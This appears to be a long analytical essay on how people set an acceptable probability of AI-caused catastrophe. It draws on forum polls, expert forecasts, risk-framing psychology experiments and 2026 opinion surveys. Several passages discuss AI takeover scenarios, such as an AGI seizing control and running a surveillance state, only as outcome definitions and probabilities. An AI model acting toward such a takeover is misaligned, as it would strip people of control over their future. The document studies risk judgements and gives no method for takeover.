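Break-even reasoning gives a limit to anyone who can put a value on every outcome, but hardly anyone picks a number that way. The closest thing to a record of what people say when asked is the small poll about doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the median limit was 1 per cent. It was the third in a series that Denkenberger (2025) began in August 2025 with *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, and it probably appeared late that year, since it opens with a joke about the end of the year.

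Before naming a limit, voters chose their definition of doom from a list of eleven outcomes. They then gave their chance of mass loss of life from AGI, their chance of AGI taking control without such loss, and their overall P(doom). Twelve people answered the question about mass loss of life, but only five to seven answered each of the last three questions, including the one about the limit.

If five people had been drawn at random from the forum's readers, there would be a 94 per cent chance that the median answer among all readers lay between their lowest and highest answers. That range is very wide, because one person defended an answer of 80 per cent. The voters were also volunteers, not a random sample.

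The 1 per cent limit is also odd given the voters' forecasts. Their median P(doom) was 15 per cent, fifteen times the median limit, and anyone who held both views should want to stop AGI. But in the August poll, only 39 per cent of 39 voters wanted to pause AI immediately or never build AGI, and at least two thirds of the 27 who voted on careers thought it acceptable to work in an AI lab. Different people may have answered each question, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that a stated limit may have little to do with what a person supports.

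### What counts as doom

The wording of the list probably helps explain why four in five voters did not count humanity's loss of control as doom. The list had two outcomes in which AGI takes control without bloodshed, and human welfare rises rapidly in both. In one, the AGI runs a surveillance state to stop people from building a rival or settling space, and in the other it stops them with a light touch. No outcome on the list was a bloodless takeover that left people poorer or more miserable, so a voter could accept both outcomes and still dread losing control.

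One commenter considered even the light-touch version doom, because they thought it would forfeit much of the value of the long-term future. Another thought the outcomes in the middle of the list were close to impossible, because powerless people who are in the way of powerful ones end up dead. Anyone who believes this doesn't need separate limits on loss of control and extinction.

Seen this way, the answer of 80 per cent looks much less reckless, because most of the "doom" this person would risk was a future with a helpful AGI in charge. They could consistently have set a limit of 1 per cent for extinction.

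People often asked Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI. In 2023 he replied with a list of probabilities, because the question can mean many different things.

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI takeover at some point | 22% |
| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
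| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano's 22 per cent combines a 15 per cent chance of a takeover by systems that people build and a 7 per cent chance of a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. The 46 per cent includes many ways people could ruin their own future with AI's help. Someone who has these forecasts and accepts at most a 15 per cent chance of failure should go ahead if failure means a takeover that kills most people, but refuse if it means a takeover of any kind.

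Readers still found gaps in Christiano's forecast. One asked whether "dying" meant everyone, and he said he meant more than half of humanity. Another pointed out that the ten-year window left out deaths from a slower takeover. Christiano also asked people to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, because he might say 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. A limit on the chance of failure need not vary as much as a forecast, but most people would probably choose one by the same sort of intuition.

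### Chances too small to feel

When failure means extinction, the proposed limits are far smaller than any risk in ordinary experience. One in a billion is 100,000 times smaller than one in 10,000, a wider gap than between one in 10,000 and certainty. Yet both sound like "almost never". In a 2001 experiment, Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a chemical plant's yearly chance of a deadly accident was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. People who saw different figures rated the plant about equally risky.

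A daily chance of failure can sound tiny and still make failure likely within a century. Someone who settles on one in 10,000 a day has accepted a 97 per cent chance of failure over that time. At one in a billion a day, the chance over a century is about 0.004 per cent.

People also use very small numbers carelessly when they describe their own certainty, and seem to add zeros for emphasis. Scott Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex describes experiments in which people answered true-or-false trivia questions and said how sure they were. Those who claimed to be 99 per cent sure were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Those who gave themselves a one-in-a-million chance of error were wrong 5 per cent of the time, or 50,000 times too often. In a survey of about 1,400 readers of the website LessWrong, some 80 people were at least 99.9 per cent sure that our galaxy holds other intelligent life,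 and about 170 were at least as sure that it doesn't. One respondent complained that the answer box couldn't fit enough zeros.

To make one in a million vivid, Alexander imagines writing out similar predictions, twenty-five to a page. A million of them would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and only one could be wrong. Limits on the daily chance of failure are also easier to compare when converted into time. A daily chance of one in 10,000 means an average of one fatal day in about 27 years, and one in a billion means one in about 2.7 million years.

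Alexander accepts that people can sometimes say "one in a million" and be right. Anyone can be confident that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because they know how many tickets there are. He calls this having a model, and warns that the model may be wrong. Investment bankers once put the chance that their trading strategy would miss its targets in a given year at one in $10^{135}$, and it missed them the next year, during the financial crisis.

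His evidence is about forecasts and only partly applies to limits. Someone who sets a limit of one chance in a billion isn't claiming to know anything, so they can't be overconfident in the same sense, but they do need a reason for choosing that number. For example, someone whose limit is one in a million should be able to explain why they would turn down cures for most diseases at two in a million, and I doubt that many people could. The round numbers people give are probably just the nearest familiar ones.

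Survey forms add to the difficulty because they leave no room for small answers. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) collected estimates of the likelihood of extinction in the next decade or two on a slider that started at zero and moved in steps of one percentage point. In the Harvard survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the lowest choice was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Both surveys collected forecasts, but the same forms would also be too coarse for limits. Russell's limit, about one in a million over a century, would fall in the same category on the Harvard form as 4 per cent.

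People may also avoid thinking about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) lists several barriers, including the wish to avoid thoughts of death and having nothing in one's own life to compare with the end of humanity. Its researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The study tested persuasion, so it can't show how people choose a limit, but people who avoid a subject are unlikely to have a considered number for it.

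### Refusing on principle

Some people understand the question and reject it. The commenter who compared it to asking what share of the world's population one is willing to kill added that a million deaths and a billion deaths are both monstrous answers, although they would count very differently in the poll. In the commenter's view, no amount of space travel, immortality or relief from work could make either acceptable, and nobody may do "something worse than the Holocaust in expectation".

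Psychologists have studied this reaction in other settings. In 1997 Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described "protected values", which people refuse to trade for anything else, especially money. They found that people who hold such a value often see a small violation as about as wrong as a large one. The commenter's remark about a million and a billion closely fits this pattern. Someone who thinks every violation is equally wrong has no reason to set the limit at one number rather than another.

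Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 that even thinking about trading a life against money, which Tetlock called a taboo trade-off, can offend people. In one of their stories, a hospital director has to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Readers thought worse of a director who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between two children's lives, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, they respected a director who agonised over it.

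The reply in the forum thread treated the question as a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, though not in those words. It weighed the expected deaths against the lives that AGI could save, partly by preventing other catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic. If the risk of extinction from other causes is above 0.01 per cent this century, the number of deaths alone can't justify refusing a 0.01 per cent risk. The argument is strong, but it depends on AGI actually saving those lives.

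The refusal also implies a number. The Nazis murdered about six million Jews, equal to 0.07 per cent of the people alive today, so the commenter's rule about expected deaths, taken literally, forbids any chance of extinction above 0.07 per cent. If a million deaths is also monstrous, the limit falls to about 0.012 per cent, or one in 8,200. The commenter said that the exact estimate is irrelevant only "for non-extreme values", which leaves room for risks small enough to tolerate. Nobody asked whether the roughly 8,200 expected deaths over a century at Russell's looser limit would also be monstrous.

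People may also refuse to name a number because they think extinction is infinitely bad. For its *AI Roundtable Poll*, Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 50 of them what risk would be acceptable. One model favoured a limit between 0.1 and 1 per cent, to balance caution and progress. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option that even a one-in-a-million chance is unacceptable, because the downside is infinite. The models learned from human writing, so their answers at best reflect what people say. If extinction is infinitely bad, though, so is extinction from a pandemic that superintelligence could have prevented. Building superintelligence and not building it then both risk an infinite loss, so the sensible choice is whichever makes extinction less likely.

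Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had a different reason for not answering. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he was among about 20,000 researchers invited to take a survey about AI's future, and he declined after reading the questions. He thought they were written from the point of view of people who already expect doom. His objection would apply more strongly to a question about acceptable limits than to the survey's requests for forecasts, because a question about limits assumes there is a real chance of catastrophe.

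### Compared with what, and for whom

The question in the forum poll named a risk but not the alternative. Denkenberger evidently saw the problem, because the question came with nine others for voters to consider, including how good a future without doom would be, whether people alive at the time would live indefinitely, how likely a temporary pause was to become permanent, how large the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes is, and how much safer AGI could become after years or decades of delay. The answer depends on each of these, as the break-even formulas show, and specialists disagree about all of them. A critic counted 25 question marks in the whole poll and said that a proper response would take many hours. Denkenberger agreed that it could, but thought quick answers were still useful for finding out what people mean by doom.

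The person who answered 80 per cent had a subtler difficulty. They would accept a high P(doom) if the only choice were to carry straight on to superintelligence, but they wanted to build AGI, stop there, and use the pause to make the next step safer. That plan would lower P(doom). So the risk they would accept depended on what happened afterwards, while the question assumed a fixed risk. They admitted they didn't know how to allow for this in a single answer.

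It is also unclear whether people should answer for themselves or for humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that people may accept a larger chance of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction, because people can hedge against their own deaths by having children and humanity has no equivalent. A patient might sensibly take a 2 per cent risk of dying in an operation that would add decades to their life, but be horrified by a 2 per cent risk of everyone dying. If a pollster asks only "what risk would you accept?", some people will answer for themselves and others for humanity, and the average of their answers will not represent either group.

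The same paper says the public's number probably wouldn't decide anything, because a few political leaders and heads of AI companies would probably make the choice. It says that such people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. They might also feel that their rivals leave them no option.

### What pollsters asked in 2026

Large surveys that ask how much risk from AI is acceptable are hard to find, even though AI became a major subject for pollsters in 2026. Most AI polls that year asked how worried people were, how likely they thought a catastrophe was, or what the government should do.

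For example, the research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none.

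None of those words has a number attached. A "moderate" risk of human extinction could be 30 per cent to one person and one in 1,000 to another. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary of the three groups, which was that 63 per cent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Many of those who saw only a very small risk could also agree with that sentence. The limits borrowed from engineering fall within "very small", so a figure that combines "very small" with "none" hides the distinction that matters most for setting a limit.

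The poll also offered a choice between pausing AI development, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing it for its benefits. Forty-eight per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives 22 per cent as undecided. Since 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and only 48 per cent backed a pause, at least 15 per cent of Americans saw such a risk but did not choose to pause. Some may have judged the benefits worth the risk, and others may have had no opinion or doubted that a pause would work. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 60 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 44 per cent wanted a pause, compared with 70 and 58 per cent of Kamala Harris's voters.

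Other pollsters measured neighbouring opinions:

- In a national poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 per cent thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their two most important issues, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies.
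- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.
- NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters to weigh AI's benefits against its costs, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that 57 per cent thought the costs were greater and 34 per cent the benefits.

NBC's question comes closest to a judgement about acceptable risk, because it asks people to weigh benefits against harms. But it leaves out probability, and the harms could be lost jobs or electricity bills. Noetel's Australian survey named a probability. Half of its respondents refused a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the median limit for the bargain it offered is near 1 per cent. The handful of voters on the forum gave the same figure, which may be a coincidence, but 1 per cent is also the smallest number that most people use in daily life.

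*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of zero on consulting the public or regulators about its risk tolerance, because the reviewers found no evidence that it had asked the public what levels of risk they would accept.

### Asking about evidence instead

A single probability doesn't show how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn therefore wants policymakers who ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe to also ask how certain they are that it will happen, or how strong the evidence is that it will, and how certain they are that it won't. If the first answer is $C$ and the second is $N$, the remainder, $1-C-N$, is ignorance. Lohn calls $C$ the "belief" in catastrophe, and $1-N$, the part that no evidence rules out, its "plausibility". The probability is $C/(C+N)$, which takes no account of the ignorance.

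The extra questions can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and a group of worried experts put it at 25 per cent. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 per cent, if the sceptics were 49.95 per cent certain that it won't happen and the worried group only 0.15 per cent certain. They would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ over the evidence against it. Nobody asked either group these questions, so Lohn's figures show only that this is possible.

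The proposal is useful in a different way for setting a limit, because it shows that the limit could apply to belief, probability or plausibility, a choice that a single percentage hides. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and the expert is 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certain of none and otherwise ignorant. The system passes if the limit applies to belief, which is 0.1 per cent, but fails if it applies to probability, which is 25 per cent, or plausibility, which is 99.7 per cent.

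The extreme case is a new system about which nobody has any evidence. Belief in catastrophe is zero, so a limit on belief would let the system run unless critics showed that it was dangerous. Plausibility is 100 per cent, so a limit on plausibility would forbid it until its developers showed that it was safe. For a risk of extinction, a limit on plausibility seems much better, though it can be very demanding. To get plausibility down to one in a million, experts would have to be 99.9999 per cent certain that no catastrophe would happen, the sort of certainty that Alexander's trivia players claimed but didn't have.

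Analysts who combine several experts' estimates must also choose a rule for handling disagreement. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and 85 per cent certain of none, and another at 20 and 80 per cent. Multiplying their answers gives 3 per cent where both expect catastrophe, 68 per cent where both expect none, and 29 per cent where they contradict each other. Under Dempster's rule, analysts discard the conflict and rescale the rest, so the plausibility of catastrophe is $0.03/0.71$, or 4.2 per cent. Under Yager's rule, they count the conflict as ignorance, and the plausibility is 32 per cent. The system would therefore meet a 5 per cent limit under Dempster's rule but not under Yager's.

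Lohn grants that the different rules can give strange and varied results, and that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities. Belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on what no one can know, and he recommends them mainly because they show how much is unknown. They can't help with the parts of a limit that don't depend on evidence, such as whether losing control counts as failure or how many years of delay a safer system is worth. Someone who thinks it monstrous to name an acceptable probability of killing everyone would also feel little better about naming an acceptable plausibility.

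## How wording changes the number people give

A person's limit also depends on how the question describes the risk. Suppose a system has a constant chance of killing everyone, and its owners want to tell the public how large that chance is. Each of these statements would be true:

- The system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day.
- It has about a one-in-2,740 chance of failing in any year.
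- It has a one-in-28 chance of failing within a century.
- It is 99.9999 per cent safe each day.
- It should fail about once in 2,740 years, on average.

A 99.9999 per cent chance of getting through each day without failure is the same risk as a one in 28 chance of failure over a century, so someone who accepts one has no good reason to refuse the other. Yet the first sounds like a guarantee and the second sounds alarming. Psychologists have tested such changes in wording since the 1970s, for risks such as glandular fever, car crashes and floods. Most of them measured how dangerous a risk seemed or what people did about it, and hardly any asked people to set a limit. Applying their results to a daily limit for a superintelligence therefore takes some inference, which is safer in some cases than in others.

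### Days, years and lifetimes

Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, gave 46 students an article about glandular fever. Some read about risks that occurred "every day", and others read about the same risks occurring "every year". The students' average estimate of their own chance of catching the disease was 22 per cent in the "every day" group and 5 per cent in the "every year" group. When 64 students read an article about radiation from mobile phones, the averages were 68 and 26 per cent. Chandran and Menon argue that people picture near events in concrete detail and distant ones in the abstract, and that the word "day" makes a danger feel near.

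*How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) found that students rated all 11 causes of death it tested as riskier, on average, when they were given deaths per year instead of deaths per day. Cancer, for instance, was described as killing either 36,500 people a year or 100 a day. The 48 students rated each cause's risk to the average Australian on a scale from 0 to 25, once with each kind of figure, about a week apart. The gap was widest for road accidents, at 16.4 with yearly figures against 13.1 with daily ones. The overall averages were only 14.5 and 13.2, and 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings overall with the daily figures.

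The difference probably comes from whether the studies gave exact figures. Chandran and Menon wrote only that "a significant number of people" were affected, so a reader might reasonably take "every day" to mean far more cases over a year than "every year". Bonner and Newell gave exact figures, and their students seem to have reacted to the size of the figure without allowing enough for the period it covered. Psychologists call this the ratio bias. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100, though the second rate is nearly twice the first.

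The ratio bias can change how much risk people will accept as well as how risky something seems. Bonner and Newell describe a 2006 experiment by José Luis Pinto-Prades and colleagues about a medical treatment that might kill the patient. When the risk was given as deaths per 100 patients, people would accept up to a 37.1 per cent chance of death. When it was given as deaths per 1,000, they would accept only 17.6 per cent. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring what failure probability people find acceptable, and changing the denominator cut the answer by more than half. People did allow for the denominator, but not enough. If they had looked only at the number of deaths, they would have stopped at about 37 per 1,000 instead of 176.

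The plain question about a superintelligence mixes the two kinds of wording, because it mentions a day but leaves the respondent to choose the number. A respondent might want too strict a limit because the danger feels close, but then pick a number that is far too loose, such as one in 10,000, because it looks tiny. Neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger.

Part of the "every day" effect may also disappear when failure means extinction. In the glandular fever experiment, students who read "every year" thought the average undergraduate had a 21 per cent chance of catching the disease, but gave themselves and their best friend about 5 per cent. Students who read "every day" put all three between 22 and 26 per cent. The daily wording mostly stopped people from thinking they were luckier than others, and nobody can expect to be luckier than others in an extinction. In the phone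 experiment, though, the daily wording also raised the estimates for other people a good deal, so some of the effect would probably remain.

Seat belts provided an early test of stating a risk over a short or a long period. Few American drivers wore them in the 1970s, and Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that this was because drivers think about one trip at a time. They estimated that a trip had a one in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury. Over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chances were about 1 per cent and 33 per cent.

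In a study of 79 people, one group saw the figures for a single trip and the other saw the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the single-trip figures, 10 per cent expected to change their use of seat belts. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to wear them more. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the first group and 78 per cent in the second. But each group also read a short argument, which may explain some of the difference. The first group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the second read that they were "quite important".

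Slovic and colleagues also described a laboratory game that helps explain why a small chance per trip has so little effect. Players ran an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards, each with the same expected loss and the same $500 premium. Of the players, 73 per cent bought insurance against a 25 per cent chance of losing $1,980, but 33 per cent bought it against a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm. People seem to ignore a very unlikely disaster, however large it is. A chance of one in a million a day is 2,000 times smaller than the 0.2 per cent chance that most of these players ignored.

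Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, tested advertisements based on the lifetime figures in a larger trial, dividing 285 people at random into eight groups. Some saw or heard a message that one in three of them would be seriously injured in a car over a lifetime. Among people who got both the television and the radio version, 31 per cent later reported wearing seat belts more often, compared with 6 per cent of those who got no message. Observers also saw more people wearing seat belts, but Schwalm and Slovic could not trace that rise to any particular message. The wording therefore had a clearer effect on what people said than on what they did. This matters less for a survey of limits, which records only what people say, but it is a reason not to assume that they would stand by their answers.

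### Adding up a repeated risk

Most people can't work out the total risk from a daily one, so they can't protect themselves from the effects of a daily wording. McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2009), in *Understanding cumulative risk*, give the example of two drugs with a harmful side effect. The yearly risk is 1 per cent for one drug and 3 per cent for the other. The difference looks negligible, but over ten years the risks are 10 and 26 per cent.

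They also describe experiments that James Doyle published in 1997. Doyle told people that a house had a 0.5 per cent chance of being hit by a natural disaster in any year, and asked for the chance over periods from a month to fifty years. Of those asked for the chance that the house would be hit at least once, 16 per cent did not realise that this chance rises with time. Of those asked for the chance that it would not be hit, 25 per cent did not realise that this chance falls. When Doyle asked about pregnancy and contraceptives, the figures were 28 and 50 per cent.

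People add up risk over time even less well when they are told the chance of safety than when they are told the chance of failure. This is a reason to distrust a figure like "99.9999 per cent safe each day", because listeners have to work out for themselves how quickly the chance of staying safe falls. Large differences are also easy to miss, since 99.99 and 99.9999 per cent look almost the same even though the first means a daily chance of failure 100 times higher.

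The most common method among people who saw that the chance of a hit rises over time was to multiply the yearly chance by the number of years. This is wrong in principle, and it led some people to answers above 100 per cent, but it works well while the total is small. For the house it gives 25 per cent over fifty years, and the right answer is 22 per cent. The more serious mistake is to think the chance stays the same. If the daily chance is one in a million, someone who gives the same figure for a century is too low by a factor of about 36,000.

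In *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019) found the same split in how people judge flood risk. One group severely underestimated the risk over a long period, and another moderately overestimated it. The underestimators also took more risks when choosing insurance. If people set daily limits in the same way, the average answer would describe hardly anyone, and much of the disagreement would come from arithmetic rather than from differences in caution.

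Other experiments on flood insurance tested whether people buy more of it when they see the risk over thirty years instead of one. They avoided the flaw in the seat-belt study because the groups saw different figures but no arguments. Players could pay a small premium to avoid losing money in a flood. One player in a hundred, chosen at random, played for real money, with nearly $95 at stake. Half the players were told that the chance of a flood was 1 per cent a year, and the other half that the chance of at least one flood in thirty years was 26 per cent. In the main flood experiment, with 2,076 people, those who saw the thirty-year figure were 15 percentage points more likely to buy insurance in the first round. The gap lasted through fifteen rounds, even though players learned after each round whether a flood had come. It was smaller, about 6 points, among people who lived in flood-prone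 areas and already bought more insurance.

The length of the period made little difference. Players who saw a 5 per cent chance over five years bought about as much insurance as those who saw an 87 per cent chance over two hundred years. In another version, the researchers paired the same percentages with either ten or two hundred years, so the yearly risk was 18 to 20 times higher with the shorter period. Players responded strongly to the percentage. They gave some weight to the period, but the difference was clear only when the chance was 63 per cent. Asking about a "1 per cent chance over a decade" might therefore get a similar answer to asking about a "1 per cent chance over a century", though the first implies a daily limit ten times higher.

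Stating a risk as a number of people doesn't seem to help readers much with the arithmetic. McCloy and colleagues compared "80 out of 100 people" with "80 per cent of people" and found no reliable difference in accuracy. Participants did better when the question pointed them to the right subset of cases.

Waiting times are easy to picture, but they can also mislead people. "Once in 2,740 years" can sound as if there will be no failure for 2,740 years. Engineers have long had the same trouble with the phrase "hundred-year flood", which means a flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, so two can come in the same decade. Likewise, a system that fails once in 2,740 years on average has a one in 28 chance of failing within the next hundred years.

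### Good outcomes and harmful ones

Chandran and Menon mention an experiment in which shoppers preferred beef labelled "75% lean" to the same beef labelled "25% fat", which names the bad part instead of the good part. Their own third experiment combined this kind of change with the change from years to days. They asked 153 students to estimate their risk of heart disease. When the article the students read was about people who succumbed to it, the "every day" group gave an average of 56 per cent and the "every year" group 42 per cent. When the article was about people who averted it, the order reversed, with 34 per cent for "every day" and 42 per cent for "every year". It seems that daily wording can make safety feel closer as well as danger. If so, "99.9999 per cent safe each day" might be the most reassuring of the five wordings, though the articles in this experiment gave no numbers.

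The most famous experiment on the effect of wording is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second programme.

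Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. They play safe to protect a gain and take risks to avoid a loss. Switching between "save" and "die" in the description changes the starting point.

Later research supports the effect, though it is weaker than it first looked. In 1998 Anton Kühberger combined 136 papers on framing, covering nearly 30,000 people, and found a small to moderate effect. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original strength. David Mandel argued that same year that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", which would make their choices more sensible. When he wrote that exactly 200 would be saved, the effect disappeared. Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin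 later reported that the effect remained when they tried to remove the ambiguity, so the question isn't settled.

Comparisons in arguments about AI often imply a starting point. Bostrom, for example, compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery rather than Russian roulette. The surgery patient is already dying, while the person who picks up the revolver was fine before. By Tversky and Kahneman's account, people who think of the patient should tolerate a higher chance of failure than people who think of the revolver, even when the odds and the stakes are the same. This is an inference from a simple problem with exact odds and 600 lives, but it suggests that people will accept a higher chance of failure when a pollster first mentions the 170,000 people who die each day than when the pollster first mentions everyone who is alive.

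The questions "How sure must you be that the system does good?" and "What chance of harm would you allow?" are equivalent if good and harm are the only possible outcomes. In that case, someone who wants to be 99 per cent sure of good is allowing a 1 per cent chance of harm.

Asking how sure people must be that a system will do good is different from asking how much chance of harm they would accept, because the system might also achieve nothing much. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of curing diseases, a 9.9 per cent chance of achieving nothing, and a 0.1 per cent chance of doing harm. It fails a test that requires a 99 per cent chance of good, but easily passes one that allows up to a 1 per cent chance of harm. Another system, with a 99.5 per cent chance of good and a 0.5 per cent chance of harm, passes both tests although it is five times as likely to do harm. A test based only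 on the chance of good therefore treats a chance of achieving nothing the same as a chance of harm.

Asking about a single day widens the gap between the numbers people give for doing good and for doing no harm, because a perfectly safe system might go weeks without doing anything useful. Hardly anyone would insist that it do good on 999,999 days out of a million, but many people might want it to do no harm on that many. An acceptable failure probability concerns harm, so the question should ask about harm. Scott Alexander's trivia examples also showed that people who call themselves 99 per cent sure are often wrong, so "99 per cent sure" may be a looser demand than it sounds.

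### Everyone perhaps, or some people for certain

A chance of killing everyone can also be reworded as a share of people killed. In a footnote to his paper on timing, Bostrom says that P(doom) could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader objected online that this undermines much of the argument, and compared two deals with the same expected number of deaths. In the gamble, there is an R per cent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise everyone gets an enormously long life. In the sacrifice, R per cent of people die for certain and the rest get the long lives. At Bostrom's cutoff of about 97 per cent, the sacrifice means killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years.

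Bostrom's simplest model treats the gamble and the sacrifice as equal, and Jones acknowledges that his growth model does too. Anyone who adds up the life-years of people alive today must also treat them as equal, because each person has the same chance of dying either way. So must someone who cares only about their own survival, if a lottery picks the victims.

The reader thinks that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should find the gamble worse than the sacrifice, because survivors of the sacrifice can have children, rebuild and carry on what people value, while a failed gamble leaves nobody. Since nearly everyone would call the sacrifice horrible, the reader concludes that the gamble must be at least as bad. The reader objects to more than the 97 per cent figure. Using one of Bostrom's fuller models, with a starting risk of 50 per cent and a 5 per cent yearly improvement in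 safety, the reader found that the best choice under the model would be to launch while the risk was still 32 per cent.

Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy up to that level of risk, not that the risk is acceptable. He also gave reasons someone might find the sacrifice worse than the launch. Killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to go ahead is not, even if every measurable consequence is the same. A lottery gives everyone an equal chance, but it leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, which bothers people who care about equal outcomes.

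Bostrom's point about killing weakens the reader's argument more than the reader allowed. A person who thinks deliberate killing is wrong in itself can refuse the sacrifice and still accept some gamble, because they are horrified by the killing and not by the number R. But the comparison is still useful as a change of wording. A one-in-a-million daily chance of extinction corresponds to a system that kills 8,200 people every day, or about three million a year, roughly two and a half times as many as die on the world's roads. Some people who would accept one in a million a day would surely refuse such a system, even if it saved many more lives than it took. Others would accept it because it saved more lives. The ratio bias would probably make "three million a year" sound worse than "8,200 a day".

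### How AI researchers answer

For AI itself, the best evidence on wording comes from the large survey of AI researchers that gave the median forecast of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar. The research group AI Impacts runs it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents and split them at random between three versions of the question:

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
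|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% |

AI Impacts treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust, but the pattern is odd. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median was twice as high, perhaps because the narrower question gives people a story to picture. Adding a 100-year deadline didn't change the median. Respondents may think that nearly all the danger lies in this century, or they may have paid little attention to the period, as the flood-insurance players did. Either way, these answers can't be confidently converted into a yearly or daily forecast.

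Another change of wording in the same survey moved the answers much further. The researchers' median date for machines having an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116. AI Impacts says experts' predictions are often inconsistent when a question is framed differently, and it keeps several versions of its questions for that reason.

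Critics say the questions push people towards alarm. Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that some questions required researchers to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, which not all of them took for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took the survey but later regretted it, and complained that its questions about extinction didn't specify a mechanism, or what the AI could do and when. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern.

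AI Impacts has also answered the criticism that worried people were more likely to respond. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Half the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Those who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5 per cent. This is good evidence about who took part, but it is less useful for judging the effect of the wording, because all three versions mention extinction and none gives a scale for judging small chances.

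That scale seems to matter a great deal. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were almost a million times lower than under the usual wording. AI Impacts points out that researchers have seen this effect only once. It also argues that someone whose real estimate was a ten-thousandth of one per cent would have typed 0 or 1 into the survey, not 5, and that researchers who had thought hard about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

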